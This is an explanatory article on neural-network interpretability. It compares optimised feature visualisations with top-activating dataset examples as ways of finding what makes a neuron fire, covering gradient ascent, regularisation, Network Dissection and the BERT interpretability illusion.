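# Feature visualisation by optimisation: does it show what causes a neuron to fire, or artifacts?

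## What does it mean to ask what activates a neuron?

Feature visualisation is a method for studying a trained neural network by constructing an input that makes one chosen part of it respond strongly. For a network that processes images, a program starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until the chosen part gives a high output. Researchers then examine the resulting picture for clues to what that part detects. They can also run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that produce the highest output from that part. The two procedures can yield very different pictures for the same part of the same network, and researchers disagree about which better shows what causes the response.

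### Layers, neurons and channels

An artificial neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's numbers and produces new ones. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to a category such as "banana". Its first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and its last layer gives a score for every category. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) put the typical depth of such networks at 10 to 30 layers. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few layers to whole buildings or trees.

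A neuron is the smallest part of this calculation with its own output. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network classifies most of the examples correctly. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), gives an example in which a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products add up to 0.666. The function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron outputs 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same inputs and outputs zero. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. When the activation is high, researchers say that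 the neuron "fires", a term from neuroscience.

Most of the networks in this field are convolutional, which complicates the vocabulary. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so a detector for vertical edges, say, produces a grid of activations instead of a single number. A network may evaluate each neuron hundreds of times for one image, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Distill, 2019). Some researchers call the whole grid a channel and use "neuron" for the detector at a single position, while others, as Feucht and Bau point out, call the entire detector a neuron. The word "unit" covers both and refers to whichever part of the network an experiment is meant to explain.

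Optimising for a single neuron produces a different image from optimising for a channel. Each neuron in the early layers depends on only a small patch of the image, so an image made for one neuron has content only in that patch, while an image made for a channel repeats the pattern throughout. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the best-known account of the method, uses channels for most of its images.

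### The gradient with respect to the input

Feature visualisation relies on the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the input. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each input value. Each number gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. For the first neuron in Feucht and Bau's example, the gradient equals the neuron's weights. Raising the third input by 0.1 adds 0.101 to the activation, and raising the second by the same amount subtracts 0.002. The neighbouring neuron has a gradient of zero because its sum is so far below zero that no small change to the inputs makes it fire.

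The pixels affect a deep unit's activation through many layers, and the gradient differs from one image to the next. A computer can still calculate it with little computation, using the same backward pass as in training. Training computes how the network's error depends on the weights and changes the weights. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) explains that feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead. Most of the paper's demonstrations use a classifier that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each gradient has more than 150,000 entries.

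### ImageNet and InceptionV1

Most experiments on this subject use one dataset and one network. The dataset, ImageNet, is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. Its best-known part is the subset used for an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition, whose classification task used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images.

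InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, won an image classification competition in 2014. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 6.7% of the test images, compared with 16.4% for the winner two years earlier and roughly 5% for a trained human, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A newer network cut the error to 3.57% within a year, but researchers have continued to study InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes the attempt to reverse engineer it as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the internal mechanisms of neural networks. That project encountered polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so there is no single answer to the question of what activates one of them.

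The main layers of InceptionV1 are named mixed3a through mixed5b, and researchers number the channels within each layer, so "mixed4a, unit 6" identifies a single channel. Units in the early layers respond mostly to textures and simple patterns, those in the middle to things many categories share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and those near the end to something close to the categories themselves.

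### Two ways of asking

Dataset examples are the real inputs in a collection that activate a unit most strongly. A researcher might compare the top nine photographs, for example, to see what they have in common. Feature visualisation instead constructs an input to activate the unit strongly. The "feature" is the property of the input that the unit responds to.

The photographs that most activate unit 6 of layer mixed4a are of baseballs, while the image that Olah and colleagues constructed for it shows stripes. A baseball has rows of stitches along its seams, so the same unit could produce both results. But a photograph of a baseball contains the ball, the stitches and very often a glove or a hand, and the high activation is a response to the whole photograph.

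### Causes, correlates and artifacts

A property of the input is a cause of a unit's activation if changing that property alone changes the activation. Suppose a unit fires for a photograph of a baseball. If retouching the photograph to remove only the stitches lowers the activation, the stitches are a cause. If the unit fires just as strongly for a striped shirt but does not fire for a plain white ball, the ball's roundness is only a correlate, meaning that it often accompanies the cause in the data but does not itself change the activation.

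Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) formalise this comparison in *What is Missing?*. They treat the network as a causal model, a chain of equations that compute each layer's values from the previous layer's. For an image x, the variable C equals 1 if some concept, such as a dog's snout, is present and 0 if it is absent. The test compares the unit's activation with the concept, f(x, C = 1), to its activation without it, f(x, C = 0). The result holds for x, but the same concept may have a different effect in another image, because other parts of the image also affect the unit.

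Hesse and colleagues are mainly interested in the case where adding a concept lowers a unit's activation, which they describe as the unit encoding the concept's absence. A network can do this by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with another source of positive input. For example, a classifier may raise its score for "Irish setter" partly because the snout of another breed is missing. So a cause of activation need not be visible in the picture. If a unit encodes the absence of a snout, the snout will not appear in the highest-scoring photographs or in an image optimised for high activation, because it would lower the activation. Hesse and colleagues propose also looking at the inputs that make the activation as low as possible.

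Whether a property causes a neuron to fire or only correlates with its firing depends on the network, not on what belongs together in the world. When Mordvintsev and colleagues constructed images for the category "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If the network did learn to use the arm, then the arm is a cause of activation for the dumbbell unit, and an image that includes it correctly shows what activates the unit, even though an arm is not part of a dumbbell. ImageNet gives networks many chances to learn such associations, because very few of its categories are about people but a great many of its photographs include them. *Activation Atlases* found that activations of InceptionV1 associated with people support categories such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie".

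An artifact is anything in an optimised image that comes from the optimisation, whether from the network's gradients or from a constraint that researchers added, rather than from what the unit responds to in natural inputs. Noise is the plainest example. Olah and colleagues report that an image optimised without constraints fills with fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. Mordvintsev and colleagues got a recognisable banana from random noise only after they required the image to share some statistics of natural images, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels.

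Much of the dispute comes from an overlap between the definitions of cause and artifact. The noise in an optimised image meets the definition of a cause, because removing it while keeping the rest of the image the same lowers the activation. It is also an artifact, because nothing like it drives the unit when the network processes photographs. The claim that feature visualisation reveals causes therefore requires both that the content of the image changes the activation and that the same content affects the activation in natural inputs. Optimisation more or less guarantees the first condition but not the second.

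### Before and after the unit fires

In this field, "causal" can refer to what makes a unit fire or to what happens in the network afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from several AI companies and universities, separates these two kinds of explanation. The dispute over feature visualisation is about the first, but many experiments called causal interventions are about the second.

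Researchers found a unit that corresponded to snow in a network that classifies scenes. Feucht and Bau report that when the researchers set this unit's output to zero, the network's accuracy on the category "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10%. The experiment shows that later layers use the unit, but not whether it fires for snow itself, for large white areas or for slopes.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) insert an activation instead of deleting one. Their network classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They recorded the output of one early component while the network processed the sound of a vacuum cleaner, then substituted it for the component's output while the network processed the sound of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed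 its answer. The component clearly drives the classification, but the experiment does not show which part of the vacuum cleaner's noise produced the component's activation. To find that out, one has to change the input and leave the network unchanged.

### How the methods developed

In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) applied this idea to artificial networks in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, but replaced the search through ready-made images with optimisation, which they called activation maximization. They tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. They also noted that with real examples, perhaps only part of an input contributes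 to the high activation, and it is hard to tell which part by inspection. In 2015 the *Inceptionism* post brought optimised images from large classifiers to a wide public, and its code, released as DeepDream, started a small art movement. Those images showed what a whole layer responded to, and a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues applied the same techniques to individual neurons, as Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) recounts. The 2017 article also argued explicitly that optimisation separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. In a 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues share these doubts about dataset examples, which they say "merely provide correlational explanations", but they look for a different remedy.

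Sharkey and colleagues sort explanations of a unit's activation into three families. The simplest uses dataset examples, and what the examples have in common suggests hypotheses. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a single input contributed to the activation, either from the gradient or by deleting and altering parts and measuring the change. In a photograph of a baseball, such a method would mark the stitches, the outline of the ball, or the glove. The third family is feature synthesis, their name for feature visualisation. They describe it as a combination of the other two because it produces a strongly activating input and uses gradients to do so.

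They call attribution necessary for causal explanations, though with reservations. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can be a poor guide to what would happen if a whole object disappeared. Deleting parts of the image instead can leave the network with an input unlike anything in its training data, to which it may respond in unusual ways. They count accurate and efficient attribution among the field's unsolved problems. They do not claim that feature synthesis isolates causes, and they cite studies suggesting that natural examples may be more useful for interpretation.

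## How do dataset examples explain a neuron, and when do they mislead?

To find a unit's dataset examples, a researcher runs a collection of inputs through the network, records the unit's activation for each one, and displays the few inputs with the highest activations, often about ten. A convolutional channel produces a grid of activations for each image, so the researcher first reduces the grid to one number, usually its maximum or average. The grid also shows where in the image the channel fired, so the researcher can crop or highlight that region. A person or a language model then looks at the displayed inputs and names what they have in common.

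Searching a dataset for a unit's strongest examples can be slow. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed about 71 minutes on one high-end processor to search ImageNet, and 48 seconds to construct an image by optimisation. But one pass through the dataset can record the activations of every unit, so the search takes less time per unit when researchers study many at once.

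Researchers can also sample inputs from the whole range of activations instead of only the highest. For example, Clustered Compositional Explanations divides a unit's activation range into five bands and describes each band separately. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with others.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming step. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

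For each unit k, the program finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold, M_k(x). It then compares this region with L_c(x), the region of image x that has the label for concept c:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over the images. The numerator counts the pixels that are both active and labelled, and the denominator counts the pixels that are active, labelled or both. This ratio, the intersection over union, equals 1 if the two regions coincide in every image and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of the same total size score 0.04 when only about 8% of each lies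 inside the other. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Bau and colleagues tested labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They asked people whether each label described the image regions that activated the unit most strongly, and included only units for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect. Feucht and Bau describe a later version of the method that replaces the hand-labelled regions with the predictions of a second network, which divides images into labelled parts.

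### Advantages of real inputs

Dataset examples contain no artifacts of optimisation. Whatever activates the unit in a photograph can also activate it in ordinary use. A set of examples also shows variety that a single optimised image cannot. If a unit responds to two unrelated things, both may appear among the photographs, and examples ranked lower by activation can show what activates the unit weakly.

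Dataset examples are useful for checking other methods. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Other optimised images of the same unit lacked the eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The researchers checked this guess against dataset examples and found it broadly correct.

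### Correlates and the choice of dataset

The most obvious weakness of dataset examples is that a real input contains both what makes the neuron fire and things that tend to appear with it. The top photographs for a stitch detector, for example, also show the ball and the glove. Text has the same problem, because the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may share several properties, such as topic, length, grammatical form and style.

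Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the shared properties can also change completely with the dataset. BERT is a Google language model whose final layer represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron and ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia passages, and online novels.

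For neuron 221, for instance, the strongest examples among the Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event, such as an announcement about a football stadium in 2006. In the novels, they were sentences about characters pulling a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each set looked coherent, so a researcher with only one of the collections would have had little reason to doubt the interpretation it suggested.

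The researchers annotated the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons to find out how common this was. They mixed in 29 sets of ten random sentences as a control. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But they did not carry over from one collection to another, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

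Part of the explanation is that the collections differ so much that a simple classifier could accurately tell from BERT's 768 numbers which one a sentence came from. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ from one collection to the next. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences that activate a neuron most are likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances to their nearest neighbours. The two matched better where annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than where they had not (0.010), but both scores are low, so local similarity is probably only one contributing factor.

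The neurons did respond to meaningful patterns, however. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, so most associations were specific to certain collections. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting interpretations to subtle polysemanticity, which would mean that each collection reveals a different part of what the neuron responds to.

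Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a similar approach to neurons that promote a particular next word. The strongest prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied text collection. This makes the illusion less likely, but according to the paper, it could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

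Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only text and suggested images as future work. In principle, the same dependence on the dataset exists for images. *Activation Atlases* used a million ImageNet photographs, and it warns that its maps can show only activations that occur in that sample.

### Random directions also look meaningful

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) casts doubt on whether a coherent set of examples indicates that the network uses a unit to represent something in particular. If φ(x) is the list of activations that a layer produces for image x, then ranking images by the activation of unit i is the same as ranking them by the inner product ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, where e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a list of random numbers, v, and ranked the images by ⟨φ(x), v⟩. This product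 is a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all the units in the layer, so there is no reason to expect it to correspond to any one thing.

The top images for random directions still looked alike. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left, and those for other directions were digits with similar strokes. The researchers got the same result with AlexNet and photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that individual units have no special status. They based this on a selection of rows of images, which they judged themselves. But Bolukbasi and colleagues also included 33 random directions in their blind test, and both annotators found a pattern for 82% of them, about the same as for neurons.

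This may be because most directions represent something, or because the top ten inputs look alike for almost any direction, in which case the similarity is weak evidence. Bau and colleagues tested the question with Network Dissection. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it afterwards classifies images exactly as before. If every direction were equally meaningful, the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

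Unlike inspection of the top ten images, this measure separates AlexNet's units from random directions, possibly because it uses every labelled image. But it depends on Broden's labels, and a rotated direction could match a concept that Broden lacks. A shared theme in a unit's top images still does not show that the unit is a natural part to study. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that dataset examples alone cannot identify a network's basic units of computation.

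### Reading concepts into the examples

Sharkey and colleagues also warn that people may project their own concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. The BERT experiment suggests that this happens easily, since at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Individual annotators differed widely, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

An automatic method avoids this variation but must choose from a fixed vocabulary. For one unit in AlexNet, Network Dissection chose the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the images, but they imply different responses to a striped shirt. If the best description is missing from Broden, Network Dissection returns the nearest available label or none.

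### The effect of a cut-off

Every selection of top examples needs a cut-off, either a number of inputs or a minimum activation. Zhou and colleagues analyse minimum-activation cut-offs and identify two problems, which they call boundary bias and threshold instability.

Boundary bias arises because strong activations are rare. If the number of inputs halves with every one-point rise in activation, half of the inputs above any cut-off lie within one point of it. Zhou and colleagues define the boundary mass as the share of selected inputs whose activation lies between the cut-off m and m + δ, for a small δ. This share is approximately h(m) × δ, where the hazard rate h(m) is the density of inputs at activation m divided by the fraction of inputs above m. When the hazard rate is high, a random sample of the selected inputs contains mostly inputs that barely exceed the cut-off, but researchers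 may take them as typical of strong activation.

Threshold instability means that a slightly higher cut-off removes some inputs from the selection entirely. Zhou and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is infinite between the old selection and the new one. But this divergence is infinite whenever one distribution excludes anything that the other includes, however little, so an infinite value does not show that the change is large. They also used a measure without this property in a simulation with artificial two-dimensional data. A small increase in the target activation shifted between 1.7 and 3.5% of the total probability with a hard cut-off, and between 1.3 and 1.9% with a smoother weighting that they propose. The size of the problem depended on how extreme the target was. The boundary mass was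 nearly the same for both methods at the lowest target (1.03% and 1.01%) but more than twice as large for the hard cut-off at the highest (1.86% and 0.83%).

Showing only the strongest inputs creates a different problem, because a few extreme cases then represent everything that activates the neuron. Zhou and colleagues give an example from the vision model DINOv3. For one unit, images with moderate activation showed green surfaces and painted lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. Images with high activation consistently showed a tennis ball, in varying surroundings. The researchers generated these images with their own method, so they don't directly test how the unit responds to photographs. But the example shows how a description based on the extremes ("tennis ball") could omit much of what activates a unit.

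### Testing a description on all inputs

Researchers often test a description of a unit by showing people the inputs that activate it most and asking whether the description fits them. Bau and colleagues did this with 15 images per unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this test measures only one of the two things that matter.

A description such as "dog" is a prediction that the unit fires when the input contains a dog and not otherwise. Recall is the fraction of the firing inputs that fit the description, and precision is the fraction of the inputs fitting the description that make the unit fire. Raters estimate recall when they look at the top inputs and count how many fit. They never see inputs that fit the description but leave the unit inactive, so such inputs cannot lower the score.

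Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires for pets. Out of six images, it fires for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, although it is wrong about half the images. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only intersection over union ranks "pet" above the other labels. Something that merely correlates with what makes a unit fire can also pass a recall test. If every top photograph contains a glove, "glove" has perfect recall, even if the unit doesn't fire for thousands of other photographs of gloves.

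The researchers turned this example into two tests for 18 measures of how well a description fits. They started with a correct description and either randomly removed half of its labels or added false labels until there were twice as many. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Recall fell for 99% of neurons when labels were missing but for none when there were extra ones. Five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union and the correlation between labels and activations. But correlation failed when they calculated it from a sample in which half the inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations. This kind of sampling is common in work on language models, and it makes correlation more like recall.

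In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used correlation in a study with human raters. For n inputs, with a_i as the unit's activation and c_i as the label for the concept, the correlation is

ρ = (1/n) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. It is high when the concept is present in inputs with high activation and absent from the rest, so weak activations count as well as strong ones.

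Collecting three ratings for every image in the collection would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Raters also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 images, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false sightings and about 44 correct ones. The researchers therefore used an image-and-text model to guess which images would contribute most to the sum, showed raters mainly those, and corrected the result for the uneven sampling. They also combined the ratings with the model's own estimate of whether the concept was present. Together these steps reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

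The study compared five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. Two systems that use large language models to write descriptions, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, scored about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these systems write overly specific descriptions because they focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and that the descriptions vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

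All of these scores are low. A correlation of 0.19 means the description accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Rating errors and the limit of one concept per description probably explain some of the shortfall. In an automated version of the test on one of the classifiers, a variant of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of about four. So descriptions that sound convincing beside the top images can leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

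A high correlation would still not establish a cause. Using the whole collection is clearly better than looking at the top few images, because photographs of gloves without baseballs count against "glove" as a description of the stitch detector. But this works only if the collection contains such photographs and someone has labelled them. If stitches and gloves always appeared together, their labels would be identical and would correlate equally with the unit, however large the collection. Telling them apart would take an image that has one without the other.

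## How does optimisation construct an image that activates a neuron?

Optimisation changes an image's pixels in whatever way raises the neuron's activation. Because it constructs the image instead of selecting an existing photograph, it can in principle show a baseball's stitches without the ball.

### The algorithm

The basic procedure is gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
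3. Calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixel values.
4. Change each pixel value by a small multiple of its entry in the gradient.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image.

Nguyen and colleagues write the fourth step as

x_(t+1) = x_t + ε ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

Here x_t is the image after t steps, a(x_t) is the unit's activation for that image, and ε is the step size, which researchers choose by trial and error. The program stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a fixed number of steps. The rule has hardly changed since 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies it in the same form to neurons and channels.

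In Feucht and Bau's example, one gradient ascent step of size 0.1 changes the first neuron's inputs from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.234, 0.398 and 0.701, and raises its activation from 0.666 to about 0.780. The neuron's gradient stays the same as long as it fires, so every further step adds another 0.114, and the activation can grow without limit. In practice, programs keep the pixel values within a fixed range. Gradient ascent can't change the inputs for the neighbouring neuron, because that neuron's gradient is zero.

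In a deep network, the program has to recalculate the gradient at every step. The activation also has many separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs towards one of them, a local maximum, where no small change to the image raises the activation. A completely different image might activate the neuron more.

Maximising the activation alone usually produces noise, so most researchers maximise a combined objective:

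a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty that is large for images with some unnatural property, and the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is zero, the program maximises only the activation. If λ is very large, the program produces an image that has a low penalty but barely activates the unit. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), for example, subtracts one penalty for large pixel values and another for differences between neighbouring pixels, each with its own weight. Other researchers blur the image slightly before each step instead of using a formula for R.

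### The choice of target

The activation a(x) can be the output of any part of the network, or a combination of several outputs. *Feature Visualization* compares five common targets.

| Target | What the program maximises | What the image tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position | A pattern in one patch of the image |
| Channel | The channel's activation over all positions | The same pattern throughout the image |
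| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all activations in the layer, added up | An exaggeration of whatever the layer already responds to |
| Class score | The score for a category before softmax | Evidence for the category |
| Class probability | The probability of the category after softmax | What distinguishes the category from others |

Softmax is the function that converts a classifier's scores into probabilities. If a_k is the score for category k, its probability is

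p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

where the sum runs over all categories. Suppose an image has a score of 5 for "banana" and 5 for "lemon", and the other categories are negligible. The probability of "banana" is 0.5. Raising the score for "banana" to 10 increases the probability to 0.993, but so does lowering the score for "lemon" to 0. An ImageNet classifier has 999 other scores to lower, and the gradient includes all of them:

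∂ log p_k/∂x = ∂a_k/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂a_j/∂x

The second term removes evidence for whichever categories are currently probable. The image may therefore contain evidence against a lemon that isn't evidence for a banana. Such content helps raise the probability of "banana" but not its score.

Olah and colleagues found that maximising a category's score gave better-looking images than maximising its probability, which softmax computes from the scores of all categories. The standard explanation is that the optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the other categories' scores, but they also suggest that softmax may make the optimisation harder. Researchers working on adversarial examples get around that difficulty by rewriting the objective in a mathematically equivalent form. Olah and colleagues tried this and saw no improvement, which is some evidence against their suggestion, although they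 judged the images by eye.

An image that maximises one unit's score may raise other units' scores even more. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit too, since the two antelopes look alike. They recommend softmax for researchers who want to know what activates a unit more than the others, but the score is the better target for those who only want to know what activates it.

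Researchers can also maximise the combined activation of several units. When Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. Such a combination is a direction in activation space, and the algorithm optimises it in the same way as a single unit.

### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps of Adam for most of its images. Adam is a common variant of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size separately for each number, based on that number's recent gradients. The learning rate, which sets the overall size of the steps, is 0.05.

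The program stores the image as a set of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and adjusts the strength of each wave rather than the pixels directly. This is called the Fourier representation. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, whereas the strengths of the waves vary independently. Olah and colleagues also rescaled the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, which slows the growth of fine detail. The red, green and blue values in photographs also tend to rise and fall together, so they measured these correlations in the training images and replaced the three colours with three uncorrelated mixtures.

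At each step, the program converts the waves into pixels and alters the image slightly before the network processes it:

- It adds a border of 16 pixels, which prevents artifacts at the edges.
- It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels in a random direction.
- It multiplies the size by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
- It rotates the image by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
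- It shifts the image again, by up to 8 pixels.
- It crops the border.

The network then computes the channel's activation for the altered image, and the program uses the gradient to update the waves. Because the position, size and angle keep changing, over many steps the updates strengthen patterns that activate the channel despite these changes and add little to patterns that need every pixel in exactly the right place.

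Changing from pixels to waves affects the result. The peaks of the activation stay where they are, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so the same starting image can lead to a different peak. Mathematicians call this preconditioning. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether it only speeds up the search or also favours certain kinds of images. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it would reach the same result, only more slowly. But without any other regulariser, the wave representation still seemed to reduce fine-grained noise.

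### Why runs differ

The result depends on the starting noise, the random alterations and the settings. According to Nguyen and colleagues, different random starts often lead to similar images. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) ran the optimisation six times for each of eight ImageNet categories. Even with the same noise image, settings and random seed, the six images for each category were similar but not identical. One likely reason is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which produces tiny rounding differences that can grow over thousands of steps.

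Larger changes in the settings can alter what the image contains. Carloni's images of everyday objects were broadly stable when he varied the strength of the regularisers. He then increased the width and height of the image about 3.5 times, to 768 pixels, and the number of steps from 2,000 to 10,000. The image for "lemon" then contained whole lemons and slices, some close up and some far away, and the image for "screw" showed screws from several angles. Carloni attributes the variety to the larger image, although he changed both settings at once.

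Optimised images were much less stable for a medical classifier. Carloni trained a classifier to tell male from female patients in chest X-rays. The optimised image for "female" varied greatly with the learning rate, the amount of random shifting and the strength of one regulariser, and it was hard to interpret whatever the settings. Retraining the whole network instead of only its last layer raised the accuracy from 80 to 96%, but made the images even more abstract. So a unit can have learned something useful even if its optimised image is unintelligible.

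The choice of trained network also matters. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies the method to classifiers of tissue samples. The researchers trained five versions of a classifier but made images from only one to save computation. They advise against treating such images as faithful reconstructions of how a network decides.

A single optimised image is therefore one example of an input that activates the unit strongly. Content that recurs across several starts and settings is more likely to matter to the unit than content that appears once. The absence of something from the image is much weaker evidence than its presence, because the optimisation may have reached a different peak. Even several runs can miss part of what activates a unit if they all reach similar peaks. For example, Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to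 both human and lion faces, and random starts alone might show only one.

Olah and colleagues addressed this by optimising several images at once and rewarding differences between them. For each image, they calculated how strongly every pair of channels in a layer fires at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ activation of channel i × activation of channel j

Each G_ij is a sum over all positions. A term added to the objective falls as any two images' G_ij tables become more alike, which pushes the images to differ. For unit 9 of layer mixed5a, this produced images of several types of balls. The term can also introduce unrelated content, such as eyes, so the added variety needs checking too.

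### Tuning the settings by eye

Researchers often choose settings because they make the pictures look better. Crook (2021), in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, an essay for the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, describes this as a second optimisation. The program adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, and the researchers adjust the program to make the images easier for people to understand.

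Crook compares this to a psychologist who tries one statistical analysis after another until a result becomes significant. This is legitimate if the psychologist reports it as exploration, but it does not test a hypothesis. Similarly, clear images cannot show that a network's units are intelligible if researchers discarded the settings that gave unclear ones. Crook still considers the method useful for generating ideas, and he suggests that the images show the most intelligible part of what a unit contributes.

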